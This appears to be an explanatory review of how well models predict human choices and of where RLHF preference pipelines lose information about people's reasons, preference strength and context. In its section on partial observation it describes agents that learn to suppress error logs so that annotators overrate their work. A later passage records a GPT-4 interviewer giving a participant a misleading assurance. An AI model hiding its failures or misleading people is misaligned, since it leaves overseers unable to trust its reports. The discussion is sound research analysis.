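### Predicting the next choice and making one

A model can predict people well one choice at a time and still behave nothing like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often until halfway through, when the odds switch. Suppose a player sticks with the first machine, notices the change and moves to the second for the rest of the game. A model that always predicts "same as last time" gets 98 of the player's last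 99 choices right. If the model played the game itself, it would never switch machines.

When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it never changed machines. It also did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. In that test, it kept applying old rules after they had stopped working.

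The two teams disagree about another game. People explore more when they have many choices left, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, explored about as much as people and scored similarly, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not respond to the number of remaining choices as people do. Both results could be correct, because the teams used different measures and a model can match people's scores while choosing differently. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine, while Binz and colleagues looked at its total score and a fitted measure of exploration.

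Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the sequence of choices. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but it did worse than those models on some tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best. It beat the specialised models on all four when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. When they left only the earlier key presses, it beat the specialised models on two.

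The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants did, and these participants never received the order. The transcript showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor should disregard the order. The test with only key presses is stronger, because a pattern of repeating or alternating choices is very little evidence of why people made them. Even so, Centaur did best with the full text, so it does use information about the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, judged that Liu and Ding had not refuted the wider programme but had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

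### Is prediction the wrong goal?

Even perfect predictions would not satisfy some critics. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that these should rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to recall an event more easily the longer ago it happened, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern from invented data as readily as it learned the real one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games far better than artificial ones (64% against 35%), but this reflects what it had learned from people and does not show that it was incapable of learning other behaviour.

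The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make a similar case in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, on the website Kritik Bakis, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in their tests, while people commonly manage about seven. Bowers compares prediction without explanation to a digital clock and a mechanical one, which can show the same time but work differently inside.

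Marcel Binz largely accepts the point. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and hoped it would serve as a benchmark for people building one. In an example from the original paper, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model given the transcripts generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability matched Centaur's accuracy in a form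 that people can read.

Centaur was useful because it showed that there was something left to explain. The final rule still only describes choices. It may fit a person who weighs both considerations every time or one who switches between them, and asking participants to think aloud could help distinguish the two.

A newer model addresses the critics' objections more directly. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built CORE from a few established ideas about memory. It stores only what it failed to predict, forgets at a rate that depends on context, and does this in six layers. It has about 450,000 adjustable numbers, compared with Centaur's 70 billion, yet it predicted choices better in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison somewhat favours CORE because it was trained on a newer collection of data, only part of which was used to train Centaur.

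When CORE played the experiments by itself, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original researchers had reported. With one layer instead of six, it reproduced only 22. Shah and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because it shows which parts of a model produce the resemblance to people. It does not show that people have the same parts. CORE was weakest on language and social judgement, and it missed an effect of wording in moral dilemmas, so it is least useful for the kind of reasoning that matters most for inferring values. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that they cannot yet interpret its internal computations.

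### When the reasons matter

A model that had captured someone's reasons should change its answer when those reasons no longer apply, and keep it when only irrelevant details change. It should reproduce the person's mistakes as well as their correct choices, without seeing their earlier answers. If researchers thought a part of the model represented a particular reason, they could alter that part and check whether the answers that depend on that reason changed. Each test would rule out some other procedures, but passing them all would not prove that the model reasons as the person does, because a different procedure could pass any finite set of tests.

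The 2026 study by Binz, Akata and colleagues found that giving language models a participant's personal details, such as age, nationality and education, hardly improved their predictions of that person's behaviour. It also found that training a model to be a helpful assistant made it slightly worse at predicting people, especially on reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that this training rewards correct answers and makes models less likely to reproduce human errors. If a developer asks an assistant to predict a customer's decision, it may therefore give the correct choice instead of the one the customer would make.

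For many purposes, such as Google's route suggestions, a model can predict people's choices without recovering their reasons, as long as conditions stay much the same. Reasons matter more when someone has to justify a decision. A bank's model might use applicants' postcodes to match a loan officer's refusals almost perfectly, even though the officer based them on applicants' debts. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know whether it was based on postcode or debt.

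Reasons also matter when a new option appears. The office worker who wrote that visiting an abattoir "put me off meat" has ordered soup ever since, and a model trained on the till record will keep predicting soup. Suppose the canteen then starts selling chicken grown from cells, without slaughter. The worker may be glad to try it if they object to killing animals, but will not if the visit left them disgusted by flesh. The orders and the message fit both explanations, but the worker could probably say which is right.

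## Where do these limits enter a human feedback pipeline?

People can often say why they chose something, but the standard human feedback pipeline doesn't collect their reasons. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. Answer A tells them to see a doctor. Answer B says that probably nothing is wrong and suggests going to bed earlier. An annotator clicks on A, and the click becomes one of many comparisons used in training the next version of the chatbot.

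### One comparison from start to finish

The developers begin by writing guidelines. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request much like this one, to which three sensible principles apply: be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. An annotator who puts referral first will pick A, while one who puts calm first may pick B. Some developers give annotators even more discretion. For an early dataset, Anthropic largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

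Next, the developers choose the annotators. One of OpenAI's four criteria when it hired people to train InstructGPT was whether they agreed with its own researchers. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes agreement among the annotators weak evidence that anyone else would agree.

The annotator then sees two answers and very little about the user. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that what a value requires depends on the situation, including the user's culture, experiences and mood. B may be the better answer for someone with a newborn, and A for someone who has felt this way for three months. If the user also mentioned chest pain and neither answer took it seriously, the annotator still has to pick one, and training will raise the score of a bad answer.

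After raters click the response they prefer, developers fit a reward model to all the comparisons and train the language model to score well on it, losing some information about the raters' values and reasoning at each stage.

| Stage | What gets lost | Could better data restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing guidelines | Which principle wins when two conflict | No, because somebody has to decide, but they can record the decision |
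| Choosing annotators | The judgement of everyone the developers did not hire | Yes, by recruiting more widely |
| Showing two answers | The user's situation, and all the answers the model did not produce | Partly, by giving more background and more varied answers |
| Picking one | The reason, the strength of the preference and the option "neither" | Mostly, by asking, though people can be wrong about their reasons |
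| Fitting the reward model | Who chose, and by what standard | Often the developers already have this and need only keep it |
| Training the language model | The disagreement behind a narrow win | No, this needs a different training method |

Critics most often mention the loss of the reason behind a preference. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) objects that current methods record that an answer is better "but not why". Losing the strength of a preference can do just as much damage, and that loss is easier to quantify.

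### A slight majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 51% of people slightly prefer answer X to answer Y, by 1 unit of utility, and 49% strongly prefer Y, by 10 units. If everyone picks their favourite, X wins 51% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a slightly higher score:

r_X − r_Y = ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04

The average utilities point the other way, and by much more:

0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 10 = −4.39

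People would therefore be 4.39 units better off on average with Y, but a language model that maximises the reward score will always give them X.

The example depends on two assumptions. One is that a unit means the same for everybody, since otherwise the average is meaningless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any such comparison between people needs a normative justification. Sometimes that is easy to give, as when 51 customers like the canteen's soup slightly better with extra salt and the other 49 have a heart condition that salt makes worse. Few people would object to saying that the 49 have more at stake. It is much harder to compare one person's love of blunt answers with another's dislike of them.

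The other assumption is that people never choose the answer they like less. Real annotators sometimes do, and this helps because it makes the totals depend on how strong people's preferences are. Under Boltzmann rationality with β at 1, someone who prefers X by 1 unit picks it only 73% of the time, while someone who prefers Y by 10 units picks Y almost every time.

| How reliably people choose | X wins | Fitted gap in scores | Gap converted to units of utility |
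|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 51% | 0.04 in favour of X | No conversion possible |
| β = 1 | 37% | 0.52 in favour of Y | 0.52 in favour of Y |
| β = 0.1 | 40% | 0.41 in favour of Y | 4.1 in favour of Y |

When choosers are very unreliable, the converted gap comes close to the true 4.39, but the developers would have to know β and would need far more comparisons to estimate the gap. If choosers are perfectly reliable, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another.

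Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this noise can help. They describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user", the single person whose utilities would best explain everybody's choices. They compare the average utility real users get from a model trained for this imaginary person with the highest average any model could achieve. The method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the two.

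If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

With β at 5, this limit is about 2.5, so even unlimited annotators can't guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least twice as bad as the limit. It can be much worse when developers keep the language model close to its starting point, as they usually do, because the sizes of the scores then matter as well as their order. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which trains a model to produce answers that hold up in head-to-head comparisons with any rival's, stays close to the limit with or without this constraint.

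These worst cases don't show how much utility real chatbots lose. They do show that some of the loss comes from RLHF itself, since Nash learning avoids it using the same comparisons. No method can avoid the rest when the data contain one comparison per person.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the salt example, the developers could have avoided the mistake if they had known who had a heart condition. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity, instructions and mood.

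They prove that a standard reward model deals with hidden context by ranking answers according to their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers comes up equally often. With only two answers, the Borda count favours whichever the majority prefers, but with three it can favour a different one. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the reward model ranks B first even though most annotators prefer A.

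| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. The result is defensible here, since everybody ranks B first or second and 40% of people rank A last. But B wins only because C is included, which is harder to defend. If the language model had never produced C, A would have had the higher score. The ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on which bad ones the developers happened to include.

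The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is well known in voting theory. An annotator who earns a few dollars an hour probably has little reason to bother, but an organised group trying to influence a chatbot through its feedback buttons might have more.

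Their main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for students from poorer families. The developers ask users which answers they find more helpful, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while students who can't afford college without the grant lose a great deal.

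Hidden context often does no harm, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average utility. This condition reasonably describes tired annotators comparing two summaries, but not the Pell Grant example, where the variation comes from a group of people who need one particular answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always choose their favourite answer, no method can in general recover average utilities from comparisons alone, however many there are. Developers can, however, add other data, such as the user's income or how much the answer matters to them.

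In one experiment, the hidden context was the criterion annotators had used, which the developers already knew. Some annotators of a public Anthropic dataset had picked the more helpful answer, and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

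| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers trained the model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. A wide range suggests that annotators were using different standards. This method roughly halved the failures but lowered agreement by two percentage points. The developers could have kept the label showing which standard each annotator used, so losing that information was a limit of method. The technique is more useful when nobody recorded the difference, for example when annotators read the same instructions in two ways.

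### Judging by somebody else's standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators in RLHF usually make judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as which response follows the user's instructions better. On this view, it is usually wrong to treat their choices as showing what they themselves like, as this section has done so far. A food inspector who hates fish can still tell whether the canteen has cooked it properly. Similarly, an annotator who finds cautious medical advice irritating may pick the answer that recommends a doctor because the guidelines call for it.

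This is partly a defence of RLHF. If annotators are applying a standard, it matters less whether they have stable preferences of their own. An annotator with no view about greetings can still follow a rule to prefer the shorter greeting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want assistants to follow norms suited to their role, think existing methods already do something like this under a misleading name.

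But it also changes how developers should combine the answers. Going with the majority makes some sense if the question is what people enjoy. If the question is whether a joke demeans disabled people, most annotators may fail to notice that it does, and the majority will be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom an answer could harm, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. They also describe a case in which the same person might answer the two questions differently. Most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, but some of them might still think that it shouldn't, because of what it would do to the stories' writers.

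Developers can't tell from a click which question the annotator was answering. They could find out by changing the guidelines for some annotators and checking whether those annotators' choices change. If the choices change, the reward model is learning the guidelines as the annotators understand them, and whoever writes the guidelines makes the important decisions about values.

### When annotators see only part of what happened

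Annotators can apply a standard correctly only to what they can see. They see everything when a chatbot writes a poem, but much of the work is hidden from them when a model installs software or searches the web. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF does in such cases. They assume that annotators form a belief about what probably happened and choose whichever record of the model's work looks better given that belief.

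In the paper's main example, an AI agent has to install graphics software, and the annotator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing about it, just as if the agent had never attempted it.

Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose the annotator values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −2, and a failure with a hidden error at −5, because the user will discover it later at a worse moment. Suppose also that on seeing a silent log, the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the step. The silent log is then worth

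0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5

The annotator prefers this to the visible error, which scores −2, so training rewards the agent for hiding its failures. If the annotator suspected a hidden failure more than 40% of the time, the annotator would prefer the visible error and the incentive would disappear.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that annotators overestimate the agent's work by more than before and the agent scores better as a result, whether or not it intends to deceive them. Suspicious annotators cause the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. If a successful installation is normally silent and the annotator assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving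 no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove a result for cases where each situation always produces the same record. If an agent seems the best possible to the annotators but isn't, it must show at least one of the two faults when compared with an agent that is.

Developers could try to correct for what annotators believe. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best action, while a method that knew the annotator's beliefs found it in three. One of the three was luck, since the data also fitted rewards that would have led the agent to choose a worse action. In that one, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can learn only the average value of the two cases from the annotator's choices. Even unlimited comparisons would not give them the value of each case.

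Anyone who has only the log cannot resolve this ambiguity, even in principle, but developers can often show annotators more. An annotator who saw the agent's commands would spot the suppressed errors at once. But nobody will read thousands of lines of commands, so Lang and colleagues mention combining a few full reviews with many partial ones. Cases such as pension advice are harder because the consequences have not happened yet, so no record can show them.

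### Written principles still need a reader

Some developers have responded to the vagueness of clicks by writing down their principles and training models on them. Razeghi argues that these principles still need interpretation. "Avoid harm" doesn't settle what to tell the tired user, because a frightening answer and a missed illness can both do harm. The developers could add a rule that a missed illness is worse, but someone would then have to decide how likely an illness must be before the rule applies. Each new rule raises the same kind of question, as Kripke found with the instruction to "count both piles together".

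Razeghi draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that we find out what a text requires partly by applying it to a case. Judges, the usual example, apply broad laws to situations no legislator foresaw. Their decisions are not arbitrary, because they give reasons and higher courts can overrule them. Annotators usually give no reasons, and a language model may repeat the pattern in their choices millions of times before anyone reviews it.

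Razeghi's evidence comes from Buyl and colleagues, who studied two public datasets of human comparisons about safety. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and asked GPT-4o which of two answers better followed each one. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either the principles that applied all favoured the same answer or none favoured either. When the principles agreed, the human annotators still picked the other answer 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

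Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and Razeghi describes them as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions are unfair to the annotators, because Buyl and colleagues chose the 21 principles long after the annotators had finished. The annotators of the Anthropic dataset, which has the higher figure, were largely using their own intuitions. Buyl and colleagues also acknowledge that the verdicts attributed to the principles are GPT-4o's interpretations. GPT-4o's judgments of which answer was better overall went against those verdicts less than 1% of the time, but only because the same model produced both. The percentages show that one model's reading of a reasonable list of principles does not reproduce people's choices, but they are not evidence that people chose carelessly.

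The 15–20% figure is better evidence for Razeghi's argument because it doesn't depend on what annotators had read. It also suggests a limit to the argument, since the principles did not conflict in most pairs. Interpretation may therefore matter a great deal in a minority of cases but little in the rest.

Buyl and colleagues also inferred how annotators and models rank the principles from which principle their choices favour when two conflict. On the Anthropic data, reward models trained on the human choices ranked 14–21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order to people. For two language models trained using those reward models, the figures were 44% and 71%, about as high as before the training. The reward models seem to have learned much of the human ranking, but training with them does not seem to have passed it on to the language models.

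However, the researchers tested the language models by asking them to judge pairs of answers, whereas RLHF trains them to write answers. Razeghi explains that a model might correctly prefer an answer that asks the tired user how long they have been tired, yet never ask this in its own replies. If 30% of a model's replies are of kinds missing from the test, its true failure rate could differ from the measured one by up to 30 percentage points. To find out whether models keep human priorities after training, researchers would have to study what the models write.

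### AI judges and automatic checks

Written principles became more practical when language models could apply them. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and judges which of two answers follows them better. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of an early version, in which the model was given one randomly chosen principle at a time. No principle had official priority, and their relative influence depended on how often each was chosen and how the model interpreted it.

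Anthropic has since changed its approach and published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its assistant Claude should behave and why. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

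Giving reasons is a sensible response to the problem Razeghi describes. If someone knows that a rule about referring people to doctors is meant to catch serious illness, they can tell that it hardly applies to a user who has just run a marathon. The reasons need interpreting too, but they leave fewer ways to read the rule. They also record what a rater's click leaves out, so a developer can read them and object. A model may object too, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first of its models to criticise the constitution's rule about hard constraints.

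When Claude ranks the responses, though, the ranking reflects how Claude reads the constitution, and Claude learned to read from human text and earlier feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore include constitutional AI among the methods that rely on human judgements being sound. An AI judge can be more consistent than a crowd of annotators, but its errors are also more uniform. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly ranked principles similarly to each other and differently from the human annotators. Adding a second or third AI judge may therefore correct fewer errors than a developer would expect. These models are now old, so the comparison is worth repeating with current ones.

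Another approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judges with a program that checks whether the model has solved an equation or whether its code passes a set of tests. This removes the need to infer how strongly an annotator felt or what they believed about a hidden step. But someone still has to choose what to check. Code can pass every test and be impossible for a colleague to maintain. A program that checks only test results can't detect this, just as an annotator who sees only the log can't detect problems the log doesn't show.

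Automatic checks also leave human and AI judges mainly with questions of tone and style, such as how to speak to someone who is frightened. On these questions, the reason for a judge's preference, its strength and its context matter most.

### What useful assistants show

The best defence of these pipelines is that they work. Lambert compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model that had only learned to continue text correctly gave George W. Bush, but then moved on to online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that had been through the later stages of training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Lambert adds that RLHF carries over to new subjects much better than training on example answers alone. He suggests this is because RLHF shows a model which whole responses are better and which to avoid, instead of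 teaching it to reproduce particular words.

This success is good evidence that annotators' choices contain a lot of information about what users want. It also fits the theory. Nearly everyone wants an answer that is relevant and stops when it is finished, and when people agree, the pipeline can safely ignore who made each comparison and how strongly they felt.

User satisfaction is weaker evidence about questions on which people differ, or about work that they can't see. Users who never discover a suppressed error will stay satisfied. Public leaderboards have a similar weakness because they often combine users' votes with a single Bradley–Terry model. Gölz and colleagues point out that such a leaderboard has the same distortion as RLHF, so a chatbot can do well on it while failing a minority who care much more. People's continued use of an assistant is also behavioural data, and they may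 keep using it without endorsing the habit.

Preference learning also isn't responsible for everything good about an assistant. In a system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic reports that they very rarely refused harmless requests but had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions its chatbot receives with every conversation, while it worked on a fix in training. Someone using the chatbot afterwards could not have told which parts of its behaviour came from preference comparisons.

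Developers who want to know whether an assistant serves people well therefore need to look beyond overall satisfaction. In the Pell Grant example, the share of satisfied users would rise as the chatbot stopped mentioning the grant, because most users would like the answers slightly more. The developers would discover the harm only if they surveyed the poorer students separately or checked how many of them had applied for the grant.

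## Do richer ways of asking people overcome the limits?

Developers who survey the students their chatbot has failed still have to decide what to ask. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect information that clicks and ratings leave out, mostly through conversation and often with a language model as the interviewer.

### Talking about what went wrong

Behavioural data show what people have done, which is a poor guide for an app meant to help them change. An exercise app that learned only from the habits of someone who never exercises would not help them start. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) propose in *AI Alignment Dialogues* that the user and the app should talk whenever the app's support no longer suits the user. In their example, John says he doesn't like his exercise schedule, and the app asks whether he has lost his motivation. He hasn't, but he wants more variety, so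 he asks it to add swimming.

A record of skipped sessions would fit either explanation. Someone who has lost motivation may need encouragement, while John just needs a different schedule, and one question was enough to find that out. *AI Alignment Dialogues* also distinguishes an app that misunderstands what its user wants from a user who isn't doing what they want. The app can fix the first problem by updating its records, but updating them to match the user's behaviour would make the second problem worse.

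The method depends on John knowing what he wants and saying so. If he asked for variety because it sounded better than admitting he had lost interest, he would skip the swimming too, which would show that his stated reason was wrong. Chen and colleagues tested people's reactions to such dialogues in focus groups. These can show how people want to talk to an app, but not whether talking improves the support it gives. Chen continued the work in a doctoral thesis, *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (2026).

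A developer can also use what people say instead of a numerical score. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that helps users put their values into words and picks examples for them to criticise. A language model then judges new behaviour from their remarks, so users don't have to reduce their reasons to clicks.

### From slogans to a moral graph

John was talking about his own timetable, but on contested moral questions people often answer with slogans. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed a method called moral graph elicitation to find the values behind the slogans and combine those of people who disagree. Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a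 close friend, needing one that is open is merely instrumental, but wanting one intimate enough to talk in reflects what you care about.

The method has five steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant. If they offer a slogan, it asks what they pay attention to in such choices, or for a story from their own life.
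3. GPT-4 writes a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to. If an earlier card seems to express the same value, the participant sees that one instead.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether that person became wiser.
5. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies.

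The cards are then ranked with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. If people judge card A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the comparison between A and B also raises D's score.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They used three questions, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. When asked, 89% thought their card's position in the graph was fair. As more people took part, the card most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This gives some support to the claim that the graph can pick up relevant experience, though it is only one card.

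### One resignation, two records

Suppose Nadia, a teacher, asks a chatbot to help her quit her job. Answer A is a polite resignation letter. Answer B asks what has gone wrong and suggests finding another job first. She picks A, and the developers store one comparison. The record is the same whether she had made up her mind, found B patronising or was in a hurry.

Suppose a language model interviews Nadia in this way. She first says that nobody should put up with a job like hers, and that the pay is terrible. The model asks about a time when she felt she had left something well. She remembers running a choir, noticing that she had started to snap at the singers, and staying until they found a new conductor. The model writes a card called "Leaving well", which lists signs that someone is becoming unkind to people they care about, and opportunities to hand over their responsibilities properly.

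The card suggests why Nadia chose A, and developers can use it to predict things that they couldn't predict from the comparison. For example, she would probably dislike an equally polite letter in which she left a week before her pupils' exams. Developers could check this by showing her both letters.

The card also looks like a plain record of what she said, although the interviewer made several choices in producing it.

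| Choice | What the interviewer did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a value | Left out the pay as merely instrumental | Asked whether low pay made her feel that the school didn't respect her |
| Which memory to ask for | A time she left well | A time she stayed too long, which might have led to a card about courage |
| How far to generalise | From singers to anyone she cares about | Asked whether she feels the same about her pupils |
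| What the card is about | Focused on how she leaves | Focused on how exhausted she is, which might favour answer B |

Nadia can ask for changes to the card, but she may not notice what a different question would have brought up.

### Who supplies the answers?

A published transcript from the trial shows how much an interviewer can contribute to the value it records. The participant first said that abortion was murder. After several questions about her faith, GPT-4 wrote a card directing ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved of this for Christians but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone. She refused again. GPT-4 then asked only about her own conversations, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians."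 GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

The assurance was misleading, because the exercise was meant to combine people's cards into a guide for a shared model. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to the criteria behind it. But "abortion is murder" is also a claim about what is permissible, and the card omits that claim. Someone who supports abortion rights could accept the card. Some of the agreement in the graph may therefore come from leaving out what people disagree about.

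The stories raise a similar problem because Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The lack of cycles is also weaker evidence of human agreement, because GPT-4 may have had a consistent view of which way the stories should go. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants each story in reverse. If both groups said that the character had become wiser, the storytelling would explain most of their answers.

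*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defends the general approach, which it calls "thick models of value". It compares the approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. A system might accept something as a value only if it has the right form, as a values card does, or is connected to people's actual practices. It might also require a value to hold up across many people and situations, or to improve on one that people held before.

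Such rules would help keep out addictions and passing fads, but they can also exclude things that people value. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives acquiring wealth as an example of a merely instrumental goal, yet a person who grew up poor might consider financial security part of living well. Edelman and colleagues reply, reasonably, that nobody can avoid such choices. There are infinitely many comparisons one could ask about, so anyone who selects a few already has some idea of what values are. A structured model at least makes that idea visible. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

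### Motives that people haven't put into words

Even a patient interviewer will struggle if people don't know what drives them. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a system that infers motives from screenshots. A language model first describes what the user did, then groups observations that recur or conflict and proposes a motive for each group. It repeats the process across several days. The same observation can support more than one motive. A day of administrative chores may suggest overcommitment if the user has also volunteered for extra work, but procrastination if more urgent tasks remain unfinished.

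Nine people rated the system's statements about them on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the statements deeper than those from an earlier system that mostly reported facts (1.17 against −0.37), but a little less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, though with so few people it could still be real. In a second study, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. When the agent used the inferred motives, its score for addressing people's underlying needs rose from 3.84 to 4.60 out of 7, while its score for immediate usefulness stayed at 4.87.

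One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion, but people are easily impressed by descriptions of themselves. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving his students identical, vague personality sketches, which they rated on average as highly accurate. Zhao and colleagues could test for this effect by mixing in statements written about other participants.

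The system also added its own value judgements. It described one researcher's cooking with friends as being in tension with his work and implied that this was a problem. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was bad. Another participant objected that the system had collected data on her only during spring break, so its statements described who she was that week.

### Keeping the situation and the alternatives

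Each arrow in the moral graph has a short label for its context, but Arzberger and colleagues think that a situation can affect not only whether a value applies but also what it means, what people must do to live up to it and how much it matters beside other values. For example, fairness to the worst-off may require a lender to avoid loans that people can't repay, and a hospital to avoid missing illnesses. They propose recording annotators' circumstances with their judgements, giving models several interpretations of a value, and letting systems adapt during use. This would restore some of what a bare comparison omits. However, a situation has almost unlimited details, so somebody still has to decide which ones to record.

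*Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) proposes involving people with relevant lived experience throughout development. For a mental health chatbot, this means practitioners as well as patients. Someone who has resigned without savings may spot a danger in answer A that most annotators would miss. Gautam and colleagues intend such input to complement other data, which seems right, because one person's regret about resigning is poor evidence of what Nadia would regret. Neither proposal comes with a trial showing that it produces better models.

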